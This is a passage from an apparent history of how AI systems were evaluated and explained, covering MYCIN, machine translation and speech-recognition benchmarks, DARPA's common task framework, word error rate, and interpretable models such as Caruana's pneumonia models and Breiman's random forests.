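Blinding also removed MYCIN's explanations from the test. A printout full of numbered rules would have revealed which prescriber was the machine. The human prescribers had supplied drugs and doses without explaining their choices, so the judges could compare all ten on equal terms only by their prescriptions. The group likened the procedure to Turing's test. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists correct reasoning as something one might assess separately in an expert system, and remarks that some designers do not care about it as long as the advice is good. The best evidence for MYCIN, a program built to show its reasoning, was therefore a measure of its output. Judges had graded its intermediate steps only in a study where they knew they were grading a computer.

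### What doctors said they wanted

The group had assumed from the start that doctors would not take advice from a program they could not question. Scott, Clancey and colleagues state this assumption in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, writing that people are more likely to accept a system like MYCIN if it can explain its actions. The group never ran the controlled clinical trial needed to prove this, but in 1980 it asked doctors for their views instead.

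*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians, of whom 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing and 61 were others on the Stanford faculty or affiliated with it. In one part of the questionnaire, they rated 15 proposed requirements for a consultation program on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions to physicians came first, at 1.42, ahead of being available at any time and place, at 1.14. Never making an error in planning treatment came thirteenth, and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth, at −0.45.

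The answers indicate that doctors would tolerate some errors and disliked the idea of advice without reasons. They don't show that doctors valued explanations above accuracy, because the survey did not ask them to choose. The two statements about accuracy set the standard at perfection, which no doctor expects of a human colleague either, and none of the 15 set it at advice as good as a specialist's. Teach and Shortliffe went beyond these answers and predicted that physicians would reject a dogmatic program however accurate it was. They were forecasting behaviour from opinions, and whether medicine should insist on explanations is still in dispute.

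The sample also limits the result. Only 41% of those outside the course replied, and nearly everybody surveyed had a connection with a university hospital. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged that they could not generalize with certainty to the whole country, though they saw no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently. Those who filled in the form again after the course demanded more of the programs overall but ranked their demands in the same order.

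### A trace without a justification

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, soon found that the rules the program could print were not the reasons doctors wanted. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls being puzzled within months by a simple rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The rule draws its conclusion from the drug and the child's age, but leaves out the reason, which is that tetracycline binds to the calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently. The WHY command could print the rule but not the missing steps, because they were nowhere in the program's reasoning.

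The gap became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach students from MYCIN's rules. Knowledge good enough to treat patients turned out not to be good enough to teach with, contrary to what the group had expected. Many rules left out intermediate steps. A specialist might know that A leads to A₁, A₁ to A₂, and A₂ to B, but give the team only "if A, then B", because doctors don't measure the steps in between. The short rule gives the same advice, but a student has little to remember it by and no way of seeing when it stops applying. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, points out that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case because he can reason about its justification. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving children tetracycline is there to prevent stained teeth can break it if no other drug will save the child.

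MYCIN's rules also looked the same whatever kind of knowledge they were based on, and *Major Lessons from This Work* lists several kinds. Streptomycin can cause deafness, which is a causal link. Outbreaks of one form of meningitis occur with crowded housing, which is a correlation. One hospital might happen to have seen *E. coli* infect proportionally more left-handed patients, which is chance. If somebody had entered that last association as a rule, WHY would have printed it in the same form as the others. The explanation would have accurately reported the rule, even though the rule was a shortcut based on chance.

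This seriously limits what a trace can do, especially for non-specialists. An infectious disease specialist can supply the missing steps from memory and may notice an absurd rule at once, but a student or a general physician working outside his field cannot. The group had that kind of physician in mind as a user. Storing a written justification with each rule helps, but by 1993 Clancey no longer thought such notes showed that a rule was correct. He called them post-hoc design rationales, useful for working out later why somebody had written the rule and how to improve it.

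Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018) later marked this difference in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, using "how" for a trace of a system's working and "why" for the rationale behind it. By these definitions, both of MYCIN's commands explained "how".

### Why doctors never used it

MYCIN never entered routine care, even though it had scored well and could explain its advice. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, also from the 1984 book, attributes this mostly to mundane causes. Studies had shown that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but individual doctors were satisfied with their own choices and saw no need for help. Anyone who did want advice had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. Users could not enter an important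 fact until the program asked for it. On busy days the shared research machine was so slow that a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

MYCIN would have had to be rewritten to run on other computers, and the group did not want to do it. Two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in fixing the design's weaknesses in a new system. Work on the infection rules stopped in 1978. Within five years they were badly out of date, because new antibiotics had appeared and the rules had to be updated by hand.

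None of this shows whether explanations persuade doctors, because hardly any doctor got far enough with the program to be swayed by them either way. The group stated its own conclusion in the title of an editorial, "Good Advice is Not Enough", and chose its next problem to fit the clinic's existing work. ONCOCIN, a program for managing cancer chemotherapy, replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in by hand. The Stanford Oncology Clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981, and it took doctors five to seven minutes per patient.

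## 1966 to 1992: speech recognition and the scored common task

By the time Stanford's specialists first graded MYCIN, many sponsors of American research on machine translation and speech recognition had lost trust in it. Researchers in both fields had shown their progress mostly through demonstrations, and sponsors had no common measure to check it against. The defence agency DARPA adopted one in 1986, and much of machine learning later judged its models in the same way.

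### The ALPAC report on machine translation

The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for research on automatic translation for about ten years when they asked for outside advice. The National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, which first met in April 1964. John R. Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, chaired the committee, and its members included Anthony Oettinger, who had written the shopping program at Cambridge. Oettinger had since worked on translation and grown disillusioned with it.

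ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two possible reasons to support the research. It might be an intellectual challenge worth pursuing, or it might soon save money or meet a practical need. The committee thought the agencies had mostly paid for practical results, so it looked for those. It defined machine translation as producing useful text without a person translating or editing, and it found none for general scientific writing. Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) reviews the evidence. In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown University's project still needed people to correct its output, and this took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The committee also had no reliable way to measure translation quality, so one of its members, the psychologist John Carroll, ran an experiment. From his results, the committee assumed that people took twice as long to read raw machine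 output as a good human translation. On that assumption, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers, once their time was counted.

The committee also printed samples from four recent programs and compared them with sentences from Georgetown and IBM's 1954 demonstration. The older sentences were more readable. Hutchins considers this comparison a major flaw in the report, because the 1954 program could handle only a small, restricted set of sentences, while the later ones had to handle general scientific text. The comparison was unfair to the later programs, but it also helps explain why sponsors had been too hopeful, since a demonstration on sentences chosen by a program's makers is poor evidence of how the program will handle others.

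The report ended most American government funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, thought the report might give the subject "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Hutchins warns against exaggerating the report's effect, since Georgetown had received no money after 1963 and the University of Texas carried on until 1975. The committee's closing list of work that deserved support began with practical methods for evaluating translations.

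### Pierce's letter on speech recognition

In 1969 Pierce turned to speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, this time writing alone and much more rudely. *Fred Jelinek*, the linguist Mark Liberman's 2010 obituary of the IBM researcher, quotes the letter at length. Pierce wrote that speech recognition attracted sponsors in much the same way as schemes for extracting gold from the sea. He thought that most people who built recognizers behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", relying on personal inspiration or untested rules. He called their work "an experience, not an experiment". A typical builder, he wrote, spent a lot of time and money on an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, so nobody gained any sure knowledge from it.

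Pierce also had a scientific objection, that people hear much less of what others say than they think and fill in the rest from what they know. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui 古井, 2015), a retrospective with the same title as Pierce's letter, summarizes his example of a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need intelligence and knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. In other words, he did not expect right answers without something like understanding. His argument was weaker against narrower uses, such as giving a computer spoken commands for a limited task, where a program can contain everything a person would know about which commands make sense.

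According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its own speech recognition research for several years. Liberman considers its effect even more devastating than that of the ALPAC report. Most American groups that stayed in the field worked on very limited problems, such as recognizing single words from a small vocabulary spoken by one known person.

Orr and Kang also use the letter in their history of benchmarks, but some of their details about Pierce are wrong or doubtful. They call him the inventor of the transistor, whereas Liberman writes that he coined the word and supervised the team that developed the device. They also apply his remark about mad inventors to AI researchers in general, although he was writing about people who built speech recognizers.

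### Rules and probabilities

Early speech recognition relied heavily on the study of language. Electrical engineers who read *Machine recognition of human language*, an early survey of the field, had to learn about work by phoneticians, linguists, psycholinguists and neurophysiologists to follow the research. Designers of a recognizer built on such knowledge write rules for how each speech sound appears in the signal, which sounds may follow one another, and how words form sentences. The program labels stretches of sound, combines the labels into words, and rejects any sequence the rules forbid. A linguist can read these rules and dispute them, as a doctor could with MYCIN's. But rules that only permit or forbid sequences can't help the program choose between two permitted sentences that both fit the sound.

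Fred Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, took a different approach. He had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. He had once hoped to move into linguistics and took a job at Cornell in 1962 because the linguist Charles Hockett had offered to work with him, but Hockett had turned to composing operas by the time Jelinek arrived. At IBM, Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. The program had to find the words the speaker had most probably said.

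If A is the recorded sound and W is a possible sequence of words, the program looks for the W with the highest value of P(W | A), the probability of the words given the sound. Nobody can estimate this directly for every possible sentence, so the method uses Bayes' rule:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

In words, the probability of the words given the sound equals the probability of the sound given the words, times the probability of the words, divided by the probability of the sound. The last of these is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose

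Ŵ = the W that makes P(A | W) × P(W) largest

The first factor comes from an acoustic model, which the researchers train on recordings with known transcripts. The second comes from a language model, which they train on ordinary text. A common language model, the n-gram, estimates the probability of each word from a small fixed number of words before it. If "a gray" occurs 200 times in the training text and "day" follows it 10 times, the estimated probability is 10/200, or 0.05. If "gray" follows "was a" with a probability of 0.004, the model gives "gray day" after "It was a" a probability of 0.004 × 0.05, or 0.0002.

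Suppose a speaker says "It was a gray day", which sounds much like "It was a grade A". The acoustic model might give the sound a probability of 0.03 if the words were "grade A" and 0.02 if they were "gray day". If the language model gives "grade A" a probability of only 0.00001 in that position and "gray day" 0.0002, multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.0000003 for "grade A" and 0.000004 for "gray day". The program therefore correctly prints "gray day", without using any rule about weather or school marks.

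Many linguists thought such counting could teach them little. In 1957 Noam Chomsky had pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, while the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. He argued that any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds, because neither had ever occurred in English. Liberman notes that later work showed that this is not true of statistical models in general. A model can base its estimate for a new sentence on smaller or more general patterns, and so give the two orders different probabilities.

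The objection nevertheless influenced a generation of researchers. In the late 1970s, Kenneth Church was writing a dissertation at MIT on speech recognition with grammar rules when Liberman suggested that he attach probabilities to the rules by counting examples. Church replied by quoting one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." He later became a leading advocate of counting. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek explain n-grams in 1984 and being sure that they could not be useful. He began to appreciate them only about five years later, when he kept seeing Jelinek at DARPA's gatherings.

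Liberman thinks that Jelinek had also found the answer to Pierce's complaint. Jelinek's group kept its training and test recordings fixed, changed the algorithm, and had the computer calculate the score. Each attempt was an experiment, because the researchers could tell from the score whether the change had helped. They did not need to know why English speakers say one thing rather than another.

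### DARPA's target for 1976

DARPA did not wait for the scientific foundations that Pierce wanted. In 1971 it gave its researchers until 1976 to meet a target for understanding speech. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, lists the conditions: a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, an artificial grammar, a quiet room, and cooperative speakers with a General American accent. The machine had to keep its semantic errors below 10%.

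A semantic error was a mistake that would make the machine do the wrong thing. If a user asked for "all the papers on chess" and the machine transcribed it as "all papers on chess", it would still fetch the right papers, so the missing word did not count as a semantic error. Transcribing "chess" as "cheese" did count, because the request would fail. The measure was based on the machine's answers, but it still depended on what the speaker wanted.

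Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target. Its makers combined the grammar and the pronunciations of the words into one large network, in which every permitted sentence was a path. The program searched for the path that best fitted the sound. This design took full advantage of the artificial grammar, which left only about thirty possible words at each point and so made a vocabulary of 1,000 words much easier to recognize. Under the target, a program earned no extra credit for letting people speak more freely. A program that accepted a wider range of sentences might have made more errors and failed the test, yet come closer to the machine Pierce had called impossible.

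Harpy's success therefore did little to show how well a recognizer would handle ordinary speech. It also did not secure the field's funding, as American government money for speech recognition largely stopped in the mid-1970s and did not return until 1986.

### Charles Wayne's common task

DARPA's difficulty went beyond speech. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that researchers promised to solve broad problems within months or years. They cite a 1966 project in which students were to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. After such disappointments, DARPA's staff needed a way to tell whether a project was making progress.

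Charles Wayne started a new speech recognition programme at DARPA in 1986 and made scoring the condition for funding it. All the teams worked on the same defined task with the same training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that was not competing, prepared the data and scored the results by a rule everyone knew in advance. This arrangement is called the Common Task Framework. A handful of laboratories had improvised this kind of comparison with Highleyman's punch cards, and the framework made it a requirement for receiving public money.

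Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the scored common task. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Jelinek drove the framework's development from the mid-1980s and named it. Orr and Kang credit Wayne with introducing it. Liberman credits both men with a role. Jelinek compared algorithms on fixed data inside IBM and wanted to share data and methods, partly because dictionaries and collections of text were expensive to make. Wayne adopted the idea of scoring algorithms on a fixed task and made whole research groups compete.

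One of the programme's first products was TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech named after Texas Instruments and MIT. According to *Datasets*, a chapter in an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, 630 people each read ten sentences aloud, such as "Nothing is as offensive as innocence", which made about five hours of speech. NIST released a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988 and an improved version, already divided into training and test parts, in October 1990.

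The speakers on TIMIT were mostly employees of Texas Instruments. Seventy percent were men, and 578 of the 630 were white. The makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents or speech abnormalities but left those recordings off the disc. A score on TIMIT was therefore a poor guide to how a recognizer would do with the rest of the population. Speech recognizers still do worse for some racial groups than for others.

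Few people welcomed the tests at first. Engineers who agreed with Pierce repeated his comparison, objecting that nobody could turn water into gasoline, whatever they measured. Orr and Kang attribute this remark to government agencies, but it came from the engineers. Researchers disliked the loss of freedom, and many complained that they felt they were back in kindergarten. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), older language researchers remembered an earlier time of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no fixed results and a small demonstration of something new was enough.

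Researchers soon found the tests useful. Church, as quoted in *Datasets*, recalls that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. He calls this hill climbing, in which a team makes a small change, keeps it if the score rises, and tries another. With frequent scores, researchers no longer had to wait months, or persuade a sponsor, to find out whether an idea had worked. According to Orr and Kang, some laboratories joined the evaluations even without DARPA's money.

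Hourly testing could inflate a team's own scores, as the eight experiments did in the Cambridge handout. The arrangement limited the damage because teams tested themselves on recordings they had set aside, while NIST computed the official scores on recordings they had not seen. A team that had only tuned its program to its own data could expect a disappointing official score.

### Counting wrong words

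The usual score for a speech recognizer is its word error rate. To calculate it, a person first writes down exactly what the speaker said, which becomes the reference. A scoring program then lines up the recognizer's output with the reference and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (S), where the recognizer gives a wrong word; deletions (D), where it leaves a word out; and insertions (I), where it adds one. With N words in the reference, the formula is

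word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

One of the TIMIT sentences is "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that". Suppose a recognizer returns "Don't ask me carry an oily rug like that one".

| Reference | Recognizer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ask me | Don't ask me | none |
| to | (nothing) | deletion |
| carry an oily | carry an oily | none |
| rag | rug | substitution |
| like that | like that | none |
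| (nothing) | one | insertion |

The reference has ten words, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%, so it is not quite the opposite of accuracy. If somebody says "Stop" and the recognizer prints "Is the top", one substitution and two insertions give a rate of 300%.

The scoring program needs a rule for lining up the two texts, because it could treat "rug" for "rag" as either one substitution or a deletion and an insertion. In the early years of the programme, NIST's software gave a substitution a penalty of 4 and a deletion or insertion a penalty of 3, and chose the alignment with the lowest total. One substitution therefore had a lower penalty than a deletion and an insertion, which totalled 6. These penalties affected only the alignment, and each error still counted once in the final rate.

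Anyone with the two texts and the software gets the same number, so a sponsor does not have to trust the team that built the recognizer. But all words count equally. If the instruction is "Please do not stop the pump", a recognizer that leaves out "please" and one that leaves out "not" both make one error in six words, or about 17%. Under DARPA's 1971 rule, only leaving out "not" would have counted as a mistake, because it would have someone stop the pump.

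### What lower error rates could establish

A speaker at the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) said DARPA's evaluations began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". They did this well because they fixed the task, the data and the scoring rule in advance, so a team could no longer choose a flattering example or redefine success after seeing its results. The scores also let sponsors see gradual progress and justify further spending before the research had produced a popular product. New groups could enter the field more cheaply because somebody else had defined the problem and collected the data.

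The evaluations did not consider how a recognizer found its words. Systems built on a linguist's rules were scored the same way as systems built on a computer's counts, and a team did not have to show that its method resembled human hearing or added to the theory of language. Wayne's teams could improve their machines without explaining speech, a large change from Pierce's letter, in which he had wanted engineers to wait until science had explained it.

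Some researchers doubted that this would lead to much progress. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, distinguished transcription, which turns speech into text without regard for meaning, from understanding, which turns speech into the right action, such as a correct reply. It held that transcription had few natural uses and was arguably impossible without some grasp of the message. In *Speech recognition technology* (1995), Levinson introduced two papers that put machines within a factor of ten of the human error rate and predicted that small improvements would close the gap, but he thought that machines were still far from human performance and that reaching it required a revolution in thinking.

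The record up to 2010 mostly favours the supporters of small improvements. By then, Liberman wrote, speech recognition and machine translation were quite workable in many applications, thanks to many small gains over several decades and without any major breakthrough. This counters the claim that such machines would be useless without human understanding. It does not show that they had reached human performance, and speech engineers had a rule of thumb that error rates in real use were two to four times those in an evaluation.

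It is also hard to tell how much of the progress came from the scoring. In its summary of an article by Liberman and Wayne, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) lists strong funding over many years, larger collections of data and faster computers alongside the common task. The programme had all of these at once, and nobody ran a similar one without the tests. Some of the researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* also regretted that the tests made it hard to get funding for ideas that did not score well at once, such as neural networks.

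### The UCI repository and TREC

Machine learning researchers had their own reasons for wanting common data. Hardt and Recht trace the field called machine learning to AI researchers who formed a community around a 1981 workshop, largely apart from pattern recognition. By the late 1980s, a program whose errors fell with experience was no longer impressive, and the researchers needed a better way to compare their methods.

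David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, had begun collecting datasets for such comparisons. In 1987 he put them online for anyone to download, and the collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Pat Langley, a machine learning researcher quoted in *Datasets*, recalls that many others quickly adopted it because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier findings on the same tasks. He thought it helped the field turn towards experiments.

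The repository supplied shared data, but unlike in DARPA's arrangement, no sponsor defined the goal and no neutral body did the scoring. Researchers downloaded the answers along with the questions, chose how to split the data, and reported their own results. Many of the datasets were also small. The most popular one gives measurements of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species, and the task is to name the species. If a researcher sets aside 30 flowers for testing, misclassifying one more flower lowers the accuracy by more than three percentage points.

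A later addition shows that an average can mislead even when there is plenty of data. The Adult dataset describes nearly 50,000 people from the 1994 American census, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. *Datasets* reports that a standard model is right about 85% of the time overall, but about 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women. Almost everyone in these two groups earned less than $50,000, so a program that always gave that answer would also score well on them, and the higher scores don't show that the model is better at telling which of them earn more.

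Text retrieval, the search for documents that meet a user's request, adopted more of DARPA's method. In 1992 DARPA and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly workshop where teams ran their search programs on the same documents and requests. *Academic competitions* (2023) credits TREC with consolidating the field and speeding up the development of search engines. TREC later added tasks with several languages, recorded speech and images.

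Search researchers had no equivalent of the exact transcripts used to score speech recognition. People had to judge which documents were relevant, and the collections were too large to read in full. NIST's assessors therefore pooled the documents that the competing programs ranked highest and judged only those. Documents outside the pool counted as irrelevant, so a program might get no credit for finding a useful document that every other program had missed.

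## 1988 to 2001: accurate models against understandable ones

Machine learning researchers had only just begun to compare programs on the UCI repository's shared data when the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging them by more than their scores. In 1988 he described three standards that a learning program might meet. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarize them:

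- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** the program also states what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** the program also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then does the task better than someone who has studied only the training data.

Bledsoe and Browning's reading machine was a weak learner by these standards, and so are most models in use today. A system with readable rules may still fail the third standard, as William Clancey had found when he tried to teach students from MYCIN's rules.

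Definitions of machine learning from the 1990s tended to mention only predictive accuracy. Muggleton and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an agreed way to score how well people understood a rule, whereas right answers were easy to count. They knew of no attempt to test Michie's ultra-strong standard in the thirty years after he proposed it.

### Testing whether learned rules teach people

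Muggleton and colleagues based their measure on children's school reading tests. A person studies a set of rules briefly and then answers questions about new cases. The share of right answers measures how comprehensible the rules are. The rules came from Metagol, an inductive logic programming system that learns logical rules from examples and background facts.

In December 2016 they tested 43 cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom knew logic and Prolog, a logic programming language. The students worked on an invented chemistry problem whose facts were a family tree with the names and relationships disguised. The concept they had to find, "exothermic", corresponded to "grandparent".

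Twenty-two students studied the facts and examples, tried to write down the rule, and took a seven-question test. They then read Metagol's four rules and took a second test of the same kind. The other 21 first did an unrelated task, then read the rules and took only the second test.

Only one of the 22 students found the correct rule unaided, and Muggleton and colleagues left that student out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw the rules and 5.24 afterwards. The group that had only read the rules averaged 4.33, which was close enough to 5.24 that the difference could be chance.

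The improvement is large, but the first score is suspiciously low. Five of the seven questions were true or false, so guessing on those should earn about 2.5 points. Many students may have declined to guess. If so, part of the improvement came from students becoming willing to answer. The students were also used to reading logical rules. Metagol's rules were correct, and Muggleton and colleagues note that their result depends on this.

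In their first experiment, 78 other students read rules for family relationships under labels such as "p". Those who recognized the rule for "grandparent" averaged 6.56 out of 7 on the questions about it, while those who gave it a wrong name averaged 5.04. Recognizing the rule may have made the questions easier, or the better students may have done well at both recognizing the rule and answering the questions.

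A correct rule can also make people worse at a task. Lun Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested people on simple two-player games. Compared with people who taught themselves, those given learned rules did better if the rules stayed within certain limits on mental effort, which Ai calls a cognitive window, and worse if they did not. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that ordinary-language explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a learning strategy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends Michie's third standard as a central goal for programs that do science, because it lets researchers test the quality of an explanation.

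### The pneumonia study and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American project on cost-effective health care tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Cooper and colleagues (1997) built eight kinds of model from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 more. The models included a neural network and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

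Verma and Gill (2021), in a class presentation on later work with these data, report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network was clearly better on this measure, but the models differed much less on the main measure that Cooper and colleagues used. They had each model select the patients most likely to survive, counted how many of them had died, and found that all eight error rates were within about one percentage point of one another.

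One of the methods learned written rules, which made it a strong learner in Michie's sense. It learned that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors considered them to be at very high risk. Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, and because people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

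Invented figures show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die under ordinary care, but nearly all receive intensive care, where only 5% die. The hospital records show a death rate of about 5% for asthmatics, and a model that learns this figure will also do well on a held-out test set from the same hospitals. If doctors use the prediction to send asthmatics home, as many as 20% of them may die, because the prediction was accurate only as a result of the treatment that doctors would now withhold. This model could fail in the same hospitals that supplied its data, unlike the park service's Model B, which failed when the staff moved it to a new wood.

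Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project as a graduate student, reasoned that the neural network had probably picked up the asthma pattern too, since it had learned from the same records as the rule learner. The project's members judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, where they could see the weight for asthma and change it. Caruana worried more that even if someone could remove the asthma problem from the network, it might contain others that the rule learner had missed and nobody had noticed.

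Caruana credits the readable rule with revealing the problem, which did not show in the test scores. A careful person could also have spotted it without looking inside any model, because the mistake arguably lay in the question the models were trained to answer and had little to do with the network. The models predicted who would die under the usual treatment, but doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know who would die without it.

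### Additive models and editing by hand

Almost twenty years later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the pneumonia data with a method meant to be both accurate and readable. They began from the generalized additive model, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1986. It has the form

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

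Here b is a starting value, each x is one fact about the patient, and each f is a curve learned from the data. Logistic regression also adds up separate contributions, but it allows only straight lines, so ten more years of age always add the same amount. In an additive model, the risk can stay flat until age 60 and then climb steeply. Bau describes a classic fitting procedure that starts with rough guesses and repeatedly adjusts each curve to account for the remaining errors.

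Anyone can draw the curves and read off how much each fact contributes. Suppose a model starts at −2.0, adds 0.5 for being 75 years old, and subtracts 0.3 for having asthma. A 75-year-old with asthma then scores −1.8, which the logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts to a 14% risk of death. A doctor who knows why the asthma term is negative can change it to, say, +0.3. This raises the patient's score to −1.2 and the risk to 23%, without changing the predictions for patients without asthma. Nobody knows how to make such an isolated change to a neural network with thousands of weights.

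A plain sum of curves cannot represent every relationship, although Bau writes that it can. If two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, adding a curve for one to a curve for the other will not predict the danger. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for selected pairs of facts, which a reader can still inspect as a two-way chart. In a second study, of hospital readmissions, with hundreds of thousands of patients and thousands of facts about each, they report accuracy comparable to that of the best unreadable methods.

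The additive model showed the asthma pattern again, and also that a history of chest pain or heart disease lowered the predicted risk. Caruana's 2017 abstract for an AAAS meeting, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, similarly explains that these patients probably notice breathing trouble early and get faster, more aggressive care. He believes the 1990s network had also learned these patterns. The project's researchers had not known this because their rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

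This weakens the case for an otherwise attractive compromise, in which a hospital uses the black box for its predictions and trains a readable model on the same data to look for problems. The readable model can reveal only the patterns it learns, and the black box may have learned others.

Editing works only if someone recognizes a pattern as harmful, and whether it is harmful depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited pneumonia model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive. The doctor's replacement value is also a judgement, because measuring the true risk of untreated asthmatics would require withholding care from some of them, which Caruana notes would be unethical.

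### Breiman's two cultures

Caruana wanted to read a model before trusting it. The Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman had earlier argued for putting accuracy first. Breiman had left a job as a mathematician and spent thirteen years as a consultant, working on problems such as predicting the next day's ozone levels in Los Angeles. In one project, he had to tell from a laboratory reading whether a compound contained chlorine. He built a decision tree by choosing from 1,500 possible yes-or-no questions, and it was right 95% of the time. He described the method to a prominent statistician, who first asked what his model for the data was.

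Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictures nature as a black box that turns inputs x into outputs y, and describes two cultures that study it. In the data modelling culture, the statistician assumes a formula for what happens inside the box, with some random noise. A common choice is

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ + noise

The statistician estimates the b's from the data, checks whether the formula fits, and draws conclusions from the estimates. For example, if b₁ is clearly above zero, y tends to rise with x₁. In the algorithmic modelling culture, the analyst treats the inside of the box as unknown, looks for any procedure that predicts y well from x, and judges it by accuracy on held-out data. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, which was growing quickly in machine learning.

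Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a data model are about the model rather than nature. If the model's formula describes nature badly, the conclusions may be wrong, and the usual checks often fail to reveal this. He once simulated data with a curved relationship in seven dimensions, and the standard tests did not reject a straight-line formula until the curvature was extreme.

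Breiman also argued that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and typically many of the resulting formulas have almost the same error. Each implies a different set of important variables. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events. It is a good reason to distrust conclusions drawn from any single readable formula. But he acknowledged that it applies to algorithmic models too. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

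Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a tree that explained delays in criminal trials, and one judge immediately recognized a slow district. His own method, the random forest, builds perhaps 100 trees, makes some random choices in building each one, and predicts the answer that gets the most votes. On a letter-recognition test, it cut the error from 12.4% for a single tree to 3.4%. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow how the votes of 100 trees produce a prediction.

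### The hepatitis patients

Breiman still thought a forest could teach a doctor more than a simple formula could. His first example used UCI data with 19 facts about each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. He trained on a random nine-tenths of the patients, counted the errors on the remaining tenth, and averaged the results of 100 such runs. The last column of the table shows his error rates as numbers of patients.

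| Method | Error rate | Roughly, out of 155 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% | 32 |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% | 27 |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 | 22.9% | 35 |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 | 15.7% | 24 |
| Random forest, variable 12 | 14.3% | 22 |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% | 19 |

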